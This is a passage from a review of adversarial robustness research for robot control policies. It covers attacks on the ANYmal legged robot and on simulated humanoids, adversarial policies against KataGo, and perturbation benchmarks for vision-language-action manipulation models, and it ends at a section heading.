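The perceptive controller withstood every attack that used only false commands, only false orientation readings, or only pushes to the feet. Combining any two of these disturbances toppled the robot, so testing each one separately would have missed this weakness.

The researchers couldn't reproduce precisely timed forces on a physical robot, so the real test used only false commands and false orientation readings. On flat ground, the attack destabilised ANYmal when the orientation error could reach 3°, but not when they scaled the error down to a maximum of 2°. The simulation matched the real test at both limits. To protect the hardware, they stopped the real run before the robot hit the floor.

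ANYmal's orientation estimate can be wrong by almost this much. Shi and colleagues used motion capture to measure peak errors of nearly 3° as the robot walked on flat indoor ground, and such errors grow on rough or slippery surfaces. They conclude that the risk of a failure like this in operation is "non-negligible".

The measurement shows that errors of this size are realistic, but not that they would occur when the adversary introduced them. The adversary chose each false reading to suit the robot's current posture and combined it with harmful commands. Ordinary estimation errors aren't chosen this way, but they may still occur when the robot is already unstable, since a slipping foot both upsets the robot and makes the estimate worse. The study doesn't estimate how often a damaging sequence would arise by chance, but the controller's record in the field suggests that it is rare.

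Uneven ground may give an adversary more ways to topple the robot. In simulation, an adversary that could sense the terrain turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before toppling it. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. The researchers did not try the staircase attack on the real robot because it could have damaged the hardware.

### Attack, fine-tune and re-attack

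A sequence that topples the robot can also be used to train its controller. In fine-tuning, the controller resumes training from where it stopped, and the adversary replaces the usual random disturbances for some of the simulated robots. Shi and colleagues applied the adversary to 5% of the robots when fine-tuning the perceptive controller, because too many attacks make a policy overcautious.

They tested what such a repair achieves in a controlled experiment on the blind controller. They trained an adversary that could push the robot towards only one side, and it learned to make the robot fall. They then fine-tuned the controller against this adversary and trained a new adversary that could push towards either side. The repaired controller fell again, mostly to pushes in the direction unavailable to the first adversary, so fine-tuning had fixed the weakness on one side but left the same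 weakness on the other.

The researchers deliberately left a gap in the controller's training by using random pushes from roughly the front and back only. The first adversary, which was free to choose its pushes, found that the controller fell when pushed from one side. Fine-tuning made the controller more resistant to those pushes but left a similar gap on the other side, which a second adversary found. Another round of fine-tuning improved its resistance on both sides.

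After the perceptive controller was repaired, new adversaries failed to topple the robot in simulation or in a real test, even when the orientation error could reach 5°. The robot also stayed up when an operator pushed it during the real test. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost balance. The repair barely affected ordinary walking, changing the average error in following speed commands by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

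A failed re-attack does not prove that the robot is safe, because each training run of the adversary tends to settle on one strategy. With other reward weights, the adversary made the robot's body hit a front leg or overloaded a knee motor. Shi and colleagues say their search is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses this by favouring tests unlike those already tried. On a simulated four-legged robot, its method found more varied failures in 30 tests than random testing did. It also found two failure regions that mirror each other in sideways speed and turning rate, much like the left and right falls in the ANYmal study. However, each test is defined by three fixed numbers, which gives a far smaller search space than sequences of pushes, and the comparison averages only two repetitions.

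Further rounds don't always end in the defender's favour. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) alternates attacks and defences on a humanoid over several generations, with attackers who can also tamper with its messages and commands. At one stage the defence filtered out large false tilt readings, but the robot still fell when the error grew gradually, because the early values passed the filter. The humanoid reached its goal in 25 of the 120 runs that pitted an attack against a defence.

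### Later results on two-legged robots

The most direct follow-up confirms the main finding on a humanoid, with clearer numbers. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1 in three ways and compared them in simulation under random perturbations and under a learned attack with the same limits.

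| Training | Success under random perturbations | Success under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without perturbations | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| With domain randomization | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Against a learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Domain randomization nearly solved the problem for random perturbations, but under the learned attack, the policy trained with it did no better than the one trained without any perturbations. The last policy scored 95.7% against the kind of attack it had trained against, so a differently designed adversary might still find weaknesses.

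Otomo and colleagues suggested that their Humanoid was robust because it fell so often in training that it learned how not to fall. Although the G1 is a different robot and faced different disturbances, its results make it risky to assume that a humanoid that resists constant errors will also resist errors that change with its posture.

Unlike ANYmal's adversary, the G1's receives a small penalty each time it acts, so it learned to save its attacks for moments when the robot was vulnerable. In one run, it left the robot alone on flat ground and toppled it with a few disturbances at the foot of a staircase. Training against an adversary that attacked at every step made the policy so cautious that, without perturbations, it performed worse than one trained with domain randomization. Shi and colleagues limited the share of attacked robots to 5% to avoid the same problem.

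Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested whether the training helped the real G1 on difficult ground, with 20 runs per terrain, but they did not attack the robot. With the training, it succeeded in 90% of runs on slopes and 85% on stairs, compared with 55% and 45% with domain randomization. The gains on gravel, sand and grass were 15 to 20 percentage points. With so few runs, any one of those three gains could be due to chance, though success was higher on all five terrains.

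Adversarial training helped a smaller robot less against pushes than against random changes to its commands. Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, repeated the cycle of attack and fine-tuning five times for TopA, a two-legged robot 70 cm tall. In simulated tests lasting at most 10 seconds, the robot then stayed upright for an average of 9.71 seconds under constant pushes of up to 30 newtons, compared with 8.48 seconds before. Modelling the linkages in its legs correctly had produced a larger gain, from 4.77 to 8.48 seconds. Under the strongest random changes to its commands, adversarial training raised the number of successful runs from 12 to 73 out of 100.

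Shi and colleagues did not attack the perceptive controller's 208 height measurements, because their method might not work well with so many values. The adversary for the G1 avoids this problem by scaling or shifting the whole height map at once. *PROOF* (2026) offers a defence for this kind of input, using a network that estimates how uncertain its picture of the terrain is. When the uncertainty is high, the robot stops using the camera and walks by body sensing alone. This should help when the camera fails completely, but a small, smooth error like the false tilt on ANYmal might not raise the uncertainty enough to trigger the switch.

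### Fixed pushes are still a common test

Much of the 2026 work still measures robustness with fixed disturbances. *ADP* (2026) pushes a humanoid once from each of four directions and increases the strength in steps. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) reports that its four-legged robot survived 77.29% of a grid of disturbances, compared with 50.35% for the controller on which the new method builds. Such tests are good for comparing designs because every controller faces the same pushes. They also show how large a single push a robot can take, which the ANYmal study did not set out to measure.

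Disturbance tests are much weaker evidence that a robot will not fall than that it can. *SafeMind* (2026) says it tested a four-legged robot against "rare-event and adversarial disturbances". The tests were a 50-newton push, a sudden loss of friction, 300 milliseconds without perception and a 10 cm drop. The robot did not fall in 200 runs of each. Even for these four events, a robot that falls 1.5% of the time would get through 200 runs of one event without a fall about one time in twenty. The runs provide almost no information about sequences of disturbances chosen to suit the robot's posture. The blind ANYmal controller had passed 1,000 trials before an adversary toppled it every time.

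## Simulated humanoids defeated by an opponent's unusual behaviour

The adversaries in the ANYmal study pushed the robot, changed its commands or falsified its orientation readings. In a contest between two robots, an adversary can make its opponent fail just by moving its own body. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated humanoids that beat capable opponents while lying on the ground, often without touching them.

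The robots in the paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2020, are now dated. They are MuJoCo figures controlled by policies that another team released in 2018. Researchers still use the paper's method of attack, and later work has applied it to much stronger systems.

### The games and the frozen policies

Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI built the games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by preventing it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalie. In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers meet in a round arena, and a wrestler wins by still standing after the other falls. Each policy receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints.

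Each policy learned by self-play, practising against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. One might expect this training to produce robust policies, since the opponent is always trying to win. Ideally, self-play in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, ends in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If a new opponent does better against a policy than the policy's self-play partner did, the two partners had not reached an equilibrium.

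Gleave and colleagues looked for such opponents by freezing each policy, which they call the victim, and training an adversary against it. They consider a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. Freezing also simplifies the problem. If *a* is the adversary's action, *b* is the victim's and π is the victim's policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process with these transition probabilities:

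P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = average of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) over actions *b* drawn from π(· | *s*)

The victim can be treated as part of the environment, so any standard RL algorithm can search for a way to beat it. The adversaries learned with PPO from a reward given only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its parameters. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

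### Winning without playing the game

The table shows how often the opponent won against one victim in each game. The figures for Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans come from slides by Gleave and colleagues.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

In the first two games, the adversary never stood up. As a blocker, it dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the arena. One of the three sumo victims fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

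The results therefore vary a good deal by game and victim. The most striking ones come from You Shall Not Pass, which had only one trained runner, so they could partly reflect a quirk of that runner.

Strange behaviour alone was rarely enough to win in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo Humans. An opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints each won less than 1% of those games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, presumably because the kicker can miss the goal even when the goalie does nothing to stop the shot.

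### Accurate readings and the masking test

The victim here receives only correct readings, unlike a policy in the state-adversarial model. The blocker really is lying on the ground with its limbs folded, and the runner receives the exact position of every joint, so neither a more precise sensor nor a check for tampering would help. The situation itself is unlike those the runner met in self-play, where its opponents ran, kicked and blocked.

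An attacker who controls only the opponent's behaviour needs no access to the victim's sensors but has to obey physics. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) compares this to traffic, where other drivers can affect what a car's camera records but cannot make a building disappear. Gleave told MIT Technology Review that he doubted attackers would break real systems by adding a little noise to their inputs.

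The adversary could still be winning by getting in the way. To test this, the researchers hid it from the victim by replacing the victim's readings of its opponent's joints with fixed values from a typical starting position. They changed nothing else, including the adversary's policy. The table gives the blocker's share of wins in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Runner receives the blocker's position | Blocker's position hidden |
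|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the adversary was hidden from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games. This suggests that the adversary had not been winning by physical obstruction, since hiding the ordinary blocker made the runner do worse. The false reading restored the performance that the accurate one had ruined, which is the reverse of sensor tampering. The pattern was similar in the other games, though less clear.

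Blinding the runner does not solve the problem, because the blinded runner loses most of its games to the ordinary blocker. The policies also have no fixed order of strength. The adversary beats the normal runner, the blinded runner beats the adversary, and the ordinary blocker beats the blinded runner but wins slightly less than half its games against the normal runner. Gleave compares this to rock-paper-scissors and suggests it as one reason self-play did not remove the weakness, since self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones.

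Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when more of its readings depend on the opponent. In sumo between four-legged Ants, where the opponent's position takes up 15 readings instead of 24, the adversary won far less often. That fits the idea, but it could also have happened because a four-legged robot is harder to topple than a two-legged one.

### What the activations add

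The researchers recorded 128 activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce for a given input, from the victim's network at each time step. They fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from 20,000 steps of play against an ordinary opponent. They then used it to calculate how likely the activations against other opponents were.

Of all the opponents, the adversary produced the least likely activations in the victim's network. In a two-dimensional map of the activations from Kick and Defend, they were more scattered than those produced by a random opponent. Both results support the view that the adversary drives the victim's network into states that self-play did not produce.

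Unlikely activations don't explain why the victim falls. The victim's activations were only slightly more likely against the random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random opponent almost never won in two of the three games. Evidently, most unfamiliar states are harmless, and the adversary's training finds the harmful ones. This also limits the use of activations to detect an adversary, which the slides list as an idea for future work. In Sumo Humans, even other ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as those produced by the random one, so a detector set to catch the adversary would probably flag many normal matches.

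### Retraining and the next opponent

Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner in You Shall Not Pass against the adversary that had beaten it, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary got worse against the ordinary blocker. A runner that trained equally against both resisted the adversary about as well and declined less against the ordinary blocker, which won 57% of games, up from 48% before fine-tuning.

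The researchers then froze the retrained runner and trained a new adversary against it. According to the slides, the new adversary won 88% of games against the retrained runner, slightly more than the first adversary had won against the original. It also won 76% of games against the original runner, which it had never trained against. As with ANYmal's controller, retraining removed the weakness that the first search found but left others.

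The new adversary had to switch to winning through contact, by lying on the ground where the retrained runner would trip over it. Gleave takes this change as a sign that the retrained policy was meaningfully more robust. The runner can perhaps no longer be confused from a distance, but the new adversary still beat it in nearly nine games out of ten.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that such victims had faced too few kinds of adversary, so they trained agents against a varied population of opponents. New adversaries could still win but needed more training to do so, and larger populations gave more protection. They tested the method in two games where agents observe only a few values, so how well it would work for humanoids is unknown.

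### Go programs far stronger than any human

The humanoids were not especially good at their games, but even a superhuman player can have a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, and human experts can copy the strategy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on positions from the attack, nine rounds of attack and retraining, and a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. New adversaries beat all three.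 One won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds, and training this adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. Most of the reliable attacks were again variants of the ring capture, which human novices can easily learn to avoid.

### Bystanders, traffic and physical robots

A bystander can also act as an adversary. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) simulated a robot that carries two boxes to a cart while a person walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot receives a short list of exact positions, including the person's, which is irrelevant to its task. When the researchers trained the simulated person to lower the robot's reward, the person learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and the robot froze on its way to the second box. Its average reward fell by up to 126%.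 The drop can exceed 100% because the robot loses a little reward for every wasted time step.

The cause seems to be the training. The person originally took random steps and so covered only part of the area, and the robot's network never learned to ignore the person's position. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a person who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time and so covered more ground. These robots averaged at least 5.27 out of a possible 6 points against every adversary. Lim and Soh warn that covering the possibilities this well may not be feasible in a more complex setting.

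In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystander vehicles to disrupt frozen driving policies in Highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The bystanders have no part in the victim policy's task and no access to its reward, so their reward is based on damage to the victim and delay. The driving policies' success rate fell by 80% on a motorway and by 40% at an intersection.

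These numbers are harder to interpret than a lost sumo match. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving. For example, anyone willing to block a lane can delay a careful driver, who will stop to avoid a collision. A drop in success in traffic may therefore result from a defect in the policy or simply from its avoiding hitting people.

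There is very little evidence from physical robots. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) say that, to their knowledge, *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* reports the first real-world test of an adversarial policy. They used ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place, and had an adversary control one of them. The adversary lured one robot away from the group when it used their new method, but the other robots gathered as usual when it used earlier methods, including an adapted version of Gleave and colleagues' attack. Each method had ten trials and the task was cooperative, so the results provide little evidence about contests between robots.

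No comparable test on a physical humanoid, drone or car appears to have been published. Recent projects with competing robots mostly use the competition to train better policies. *CoMaTrack* (2026), for example, trains a four-legged robot to follow a person while a second robot competes for the same position, and both policies keep learning. *HARL-A* (2025) provides simulated contests between teams of different robots.

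Suitable hardware is becoming cheaper. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) presents a table-top game between two robots that costs less than $2,500 to build. Its policies learn by self-play in simulation and then run on the real table without further training. A researcher could freeze one of these policies, train an adversary against it in simulation and let the two play on the table. The adversary would have less freedom than a humanoid, since it would control only one striker that slides across the board.

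## Robot manipulation models when images, instructions, joint readings or commands change

A household robot arm usually doesn't face deliberate attacks, but someone can knock its camera or mistype its instruction, and its motors can respond late. A vision-language-action (VLA) model must handle all of these problems in one network, which often receives the arm's joint readings along with the images and the instruction. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, the best of these models succeed in more than 95% of runs. Success rates fall sharply in tests that change one of the inputs or alter the commands before they reach the motors. The change that does the most damage differs from test to test.

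### From an image and a sentence to a movement

A movement in LIBERO consists of seven numbers: three that shift the gripper, three that turn it, and one that opens or closes it. OpenVLA, a model from 2024, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token, a unit of text in the model's vocabulary (Fei, Wang and colleagues, *LIBERO-Plus*, 2025). It then generates a movement one token at a time. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, instead uses regression to predict the numbers directly in a single pass. Its training reduces their average distance from those in the demonstrations.

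Other models start from random numbers and turn them into a movement in several small steps. In flow matching, the method behind π0 and π0.5, training mixes a demonstrated movement *A* with random noise *ε*:

*A*τ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network *v* receives the mixture and the robot's observations *o*, and learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration by minimising this error:

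‖ *v*(*A*τ, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*) ‖²

To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows *v* until it reaches a movement. Diffusion models such as CogACT work similarly, removing noise step by step. TBD-VLA applies diffusion to tokens, filling in the missing tokens in one block of movements before starting the next.

Most newer models predict a chunk of several movements at once. If a mug slips during the second movement of a ten-movement chunk, the model doesn't respond until the arm has carried out the remaining eight.

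### What demonstrations leave out

VLA models learn to manipulate objects mainly by imitating recordings of successful runs, which rarely show how to recover from a mistake. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that errors can grow with the square of the task's length when a policy is trained on fixed data, while a policy that practises and corrects itself can keep the growth linear.

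Suppose an arm has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each of 220 steps. If it recovers within one step, it spends 0.22 steps off course on average. If it never recovers, it averages about 23 steps off course, and doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the steps off course.

Models can also learn the wrong thing from the recordings. In tests by Fei and colleagues, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene only slightly lowered the success of five models, including π0, but moving the target object lowered it sharply. The models seem to have learned partly where the object usually stands rather than what it looks like.

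### Seven models and 22 perturbations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven VLA models on 40 LIBERO tasks, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. They used 22 perturbations:

- ten affect the images, including noise, blur, a splash on the lens and a shifted camera;
- four affect the instruction (a paraphrase, missing details, distracting clauses and typing errors);
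- three affect the arm's readings (noisy joint angles, a noisy gripper position, and missing readings);
- three affect the commands (noise, delay and dropped commands);
- two affect the surroundings (changed mass and friction, and extra objects).

Each perturbation has three severity levels, and each setting has five runs per task with different random seeds. With 40 tasks and 22 perturbations, that makes 13,200 perturbed runs per model, plus 200 clean ones. Each perturbed run contains only one perturbation, and the test for success stays the same.

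| Model | How it produces movements | Clean success | Perturbed success | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 97.00% | 62.68% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | Diffusion over tokens | 95.50% | 59.50% | 62.3% |
| CogACT | Diffusion | 94.00% | 58.33% | 62.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Flow matching | 95.00% | 57.38% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Regression | 92.50% | 48.64% | 52.6% |
| AVA-VLA | Direct prediction of continuous values | 95.00% | 49.67% | 52.3% |
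| UniVLA | Abstract actions decoded into commands | 79.00% | 39.68% | 50.2% |

For π0.5, the relative robustness is 62.68 ÷ 97.00, or 64.6%. Clean success predicted performance under perturbation poorly. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of clean runs but differed by almost eight points under perturbation.

Every perturbation counts equally, so the ten image perturbations make up 45% of the score. Weighting the five groups equally instead would raise UniVLA, which is weakest on images, from 39.7% to 44.2%, but would not change the models' ranking by perturbed success.

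The four models that use flow matching or diffusion are the four most robust in the table, but the advantage of flow matching depends on the perturbations in the test. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that the method helps. Under perturbation, π0 scored 5.1 points higher than π0-FAST, which has the same vision-language backbone but outputs movements as tokens. On LIBERO-Plus, however, π0-FAST leads by 61.6% to 53.6%, mostly because it does far better when the camera is moved.

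### A large loss at the mildest level

Some of the mildest perturbations in LIBERO-MOR are barely visible but still greatly reduce success rates. Light JPEG compression of the images (quality 90) lowered π0.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5%, and every perturbation at the mildest level lowered it by at least 21 points. OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T-N1.7 also dropped suddenly at that level. Yet π0.5 succeeded in 93.0% of runs in the strongest version of the extra-object test, which put five extra objects on the table.

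Chen and colleagues don't explain this pattern, and other results on LIBERO make it look odd. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel lowered π0's success only from 96.0% to 93.7%. In LIBERO-MOR, a blur of half a pixel lowered the success of π0.5, a later model from the same family, to 72.5%. The drop may come from the ten longest tasks, which make up a quarter of the runs, since failing nearly all of those runs would lower success by about this much. Checking this guess would require results for each group of tasks.

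If something other than the perturbations causes part of the step, the relative robustness figures are too low. For instance, π0.5's average would correspond to a relative robustness of 84% rather than 65% if measured against the 74.5% with light compression. Comparisons between severity levels are more reliable, because the same effect is probably present at all three.

### Severity curves

The table shows relative robustness at the mild, medium and strong levels for three of the models.

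| Perturbation | π0.5 | TBD-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur over 5, 9 or 15 pixels | 67.0%, 35.6%, 0.5% | 68.6%, 69.6%, 67.5% | 60.5%, 28.6%, 2.2% |
| Commands 1, 3 or 5 steps late | 74.7%, 65.5%, 36.1% | 68.1%, 57.6%, 44.5% | 63.8%, 47.6%, 15.7% |
| Arm's readings missing 10%, 50% or 100% of the time | 71.6%, 74.7%, 72.7% | 71.2%, 41.4%, 0.5% | 65.9%, 36.2%, 7.0% |
| 1, 2 or 3 distracting clauses | 71.1%, 70.6%, 73.2% | 70.2%, 67.0%, 63.4% | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.0% |

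Strong motion blur makes π0.5 fail almost every time but barely affects TBD-VLA. Missing arm readings have the opposite effect on the two models. Their overall scores differ by only two or three points, so an engineer comparing those scores alone could not tell whether to worry about the camera or the joint sensors.

A missing reading can be less harmful than a wrong one. π0.5 did about equally well however often its readings were missing, but its success rate fell from 68.5% with the mildest noise in its measured gripper position to 31.0% with the strongest. The model evidently uses these readings, and a plausible but false position may cause more errors than the zeros that replace a missing one.

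Delayed commands hurt all seven models more than dropped commands did, and longer delays did more harm. When a command is dropped, the arm receives a command of zero and loses a little time, whereas a delayed command makes it carry out a movement meant for where it was several steps ago. Short delays were so damaging to the simulated Hopper for the same reason. A patch covering 10% to 40% of the image was the most harmful perturbation on average, with a mean relative robustness of 32.7%.

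### Whether the models follow the instruction

Fei and colleagues tested rewritten instructions, for example replacing "plate" with a description of a flat surface for holding food. Success rates fell by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop among their seven kinds of perturbation. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 81.5% of the time.

To find out why rewording the instruction did little harm, the researchers gave the model no instruction. Its success hardly changed on the tasks that involve picking up a named object, and fell significantly only on the long tasks. They then changed the instruction and the goal together, asking for the tomato sauce where the original task had asked for the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero because the arm tended to go for the original object. For these tasks, the model had apparently learned which movement belongs to which scene,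 so the wording of the instruction made little difference.

LIBERO-MOR seems to contradict this. It keeps the original instruction and adds one to three distracting clauses. A single clause made OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA fail almost every run, which could not happen if they ignored text. The other five models kept roughly 60% to 73% of their clean success rate at the mildest level.

Both results can be true if OpenVLA-OFT makes little use of an instruction's meaning but still performs badly when the text has an unfamiliar form. Neither experiment tests this explanation. The benchmarks also differ in that LIBERO-Plus averages distracting context with two other kinds of rewriting, while LIBERO-MOR reports its added clauses separately, which makes a total failure on one kind of text easier to see.

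A high score on altered instructions can be a bad sign. One LIBERO-MOR perturbation deletes details, so that "the black bowl next to the plate" might become "the black bowl", but the arm must still pick the original bowl. If there are several bowls on the table, a model that follows the shortened instruction can only guess. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 60% of these runs and TBD-VLA in about 39%, as one would expect if OpenVLA-OFT relied more on the scene.

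In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) changed instructions in four ways to distinguish policies that are robust to such changes from policies that ignore instructions. On two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 63.6% of its unperturbed success rate when the instruction was paraphrased, 72.2% when it was removed, 87.8% when it was replaced with the instruction for another task, and 91.2% when it was replaced with random English words. The four changes barely affected ACT, a much smaller policy without web-scale pretraining. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. A benchmark that tested only paraphrases would have ranked ACT as more robust than π0.5.

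### Whether commands are the weakest point

Guo and colleagues tested 17 perturbations on LIBERO and concluded that VLA models are most fragile when their commands change, but LIBERO-MOR does not support that conclusion. The table gives the average relative robustness for each group of perturbations.

| What changes | π0, 17 perturbations | π0.5, LIBERO-MOR | All seven models, LIBERO-MOR |
|---|---|---|---|
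| Commands | 46% | 70% | 61% |
| Images | 65% | 58% | 55% |
| Instruction | 84% | 69% | 56% |
| Surroundings | 78% | 79% | 74% |
| Arm's readings | Not tested | 67% | 54% |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of error. Guo and colleagues included a constant error in every command, which LIBERO-MOR's command perturbations do not. A constant error of 0.03, on the model's normalised scale, cut π0's success to 23.0%, while random errors of up to 0.04 left it at 63.5%. Over 220 steps, the constant error adds up to 6.6, while the random ones mostly cancel and typically leave a net error of about 0.34. The arm can correct some of this drift, but the constant error gives it far more to correct.

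Strength matters too. The random noise in LIBERO-MOR has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, and π0.5 still succeeded in 68.5% of runs at that level. The 17-perturbation study used 0.3 for the same type of noise, which left π0 at 31.4%. (The two scales may not match exactly.)

The grouping is also partly subjective. Guo and colleagues count a 200-newton push on the arm as a change in the surroundings, though it disturbs the movement much as a bad command does. π0 succeeded in only 37.1% of runs with such pushes, compared with more than 93% of runs with changed lighting or added objects.

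Blur in pixels and delay in steps have no common unit, so any ranking of a robot's weak points depends partly on how strong the researchers made each perturbation. Ranking the risks for a particular robot would require knowing how large each error gets on that robot and how often it occurs.

### Moved cameras and unfamiliar starting positions

In LIBERO-Plus, success rates fell most when the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position changed. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different viewpoint and to 6.6% with a different starting position. OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2%, respectively.

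Some of the viewpoints Fei and colleagues tested are far from the original, although they call such changes modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or to another point on a sphere around the scene, at angles of 15° to 75°. LIBERO-MOR's strongest shift turns the camera by at most 15° and moves it by at most 5 cm, yet π0.5 succeeded in only 31.5% of those runs.

A second camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the gripper and shows the object up close. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% under changed viewpoints, but a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. The wrist camera is also why some models cope well with altered lighting. When the researchers blacked out the outside view, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. With both views blacked out, success was close to zero.

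LIBERO-Plus scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark's tasks were selected and graded by model performance. LIBERO-Plus generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of its baseline models could solve, leaving 10,030. It then assigned five difficulty levels according to how many of four reference models had succeeded, so each reference model's success must fall to zero at the hardest level. LIBERO-MOR instead fixes the physical strength of each severity level in advance, so it can show when a model's success stays flat as severity rises, as TBD-VLA's does under motion blur.

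Fei and colleagues also ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of several pairs of perturbations and measured whether the pair was worse than its parts. Their statistic is a covariance, but its sign comes down to a simple comparison of success rates *s*:

*s*(both) ÷ *s*(clean) compared with [ *s*(A only) ÷ *s*(clean) ] × [ *s*(B only) ÷ *s*(clean) ]

Suppose a model succeeds in 97% of clean runs, 60% with a moved camera and 75% with sensor noise. If the two losses were independent, the model would keep 62% × 77%, or about 48%, of its clean success rate under both, and so succeed in about 46% of runs. A measured success rate below that is a negative gap. The researchers report consistently negative gaps, so testing each perturbation separately overstates robustness, as it did for the ANYmal robot.

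### A generalist and a specialist in Colosseum V2

LIBERO has one arm and mostly short tasks. Colosseum V2 has 19 test conditions and 28 tasks for one or two arms, including hammering a nail, scooping up a banana and putting the cap on a pen. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT and π0.5 on 100 clean demonstrations per task, then ran 200 episodes of each task under each condition.

Even without perturbations, ACT succeeded in only 29.2% of runs on these tasks with one arm and 44.5% with two, while π0.5 succeeded in 21.2% and 12.6%. Changes to colours, textures, lighting and camera position lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 percentage points and π0.5's by 8 to 10. Morgan and colleagues attribute the difference to π0.5's pretraining on web images and its much larger vision network, which has about 400 million parameters to ACT's 11 million. But π0.5's success rate was lower to begin with,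 which left less room for it to fall, and the two models had different training settings, so the size of π0.5's advantage is uncertain.

Randomizing the objects' starting positions sharply reduced both models' success, especially with two arms, where it fell by an average of 40.9% for ACT and 51.4% for π0.5. This agrees with the LIBERO-Plus result on displaced targets. Some perturbations made the task easier. A larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up.

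### More varied demonstrations

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing conditions. Fei and colleagues produced more than 20,000 demonstrations with different cameras, lighting, textures, instructions, noise and extra objects, then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when viewpoints changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when starting positions changed.

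The way the training demonstrations were made explains this contrast. They were recorded movements from the original LIBERO demonstrations, replayed in altered scenes and kept only if they succeeded. A replayed movement can still lift a bowl when the camera is in a different place, but it misses if the arm starts from a different position, so replaying it cannot show the model how to recover. The training set contained no changed starting positions or displaced targets. Its camera angles also differed from those in the test by only 5°, so the 92.8% doesn't show how well the model would handle an entirely different viewpoint.

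### Two methods called RobustVLA

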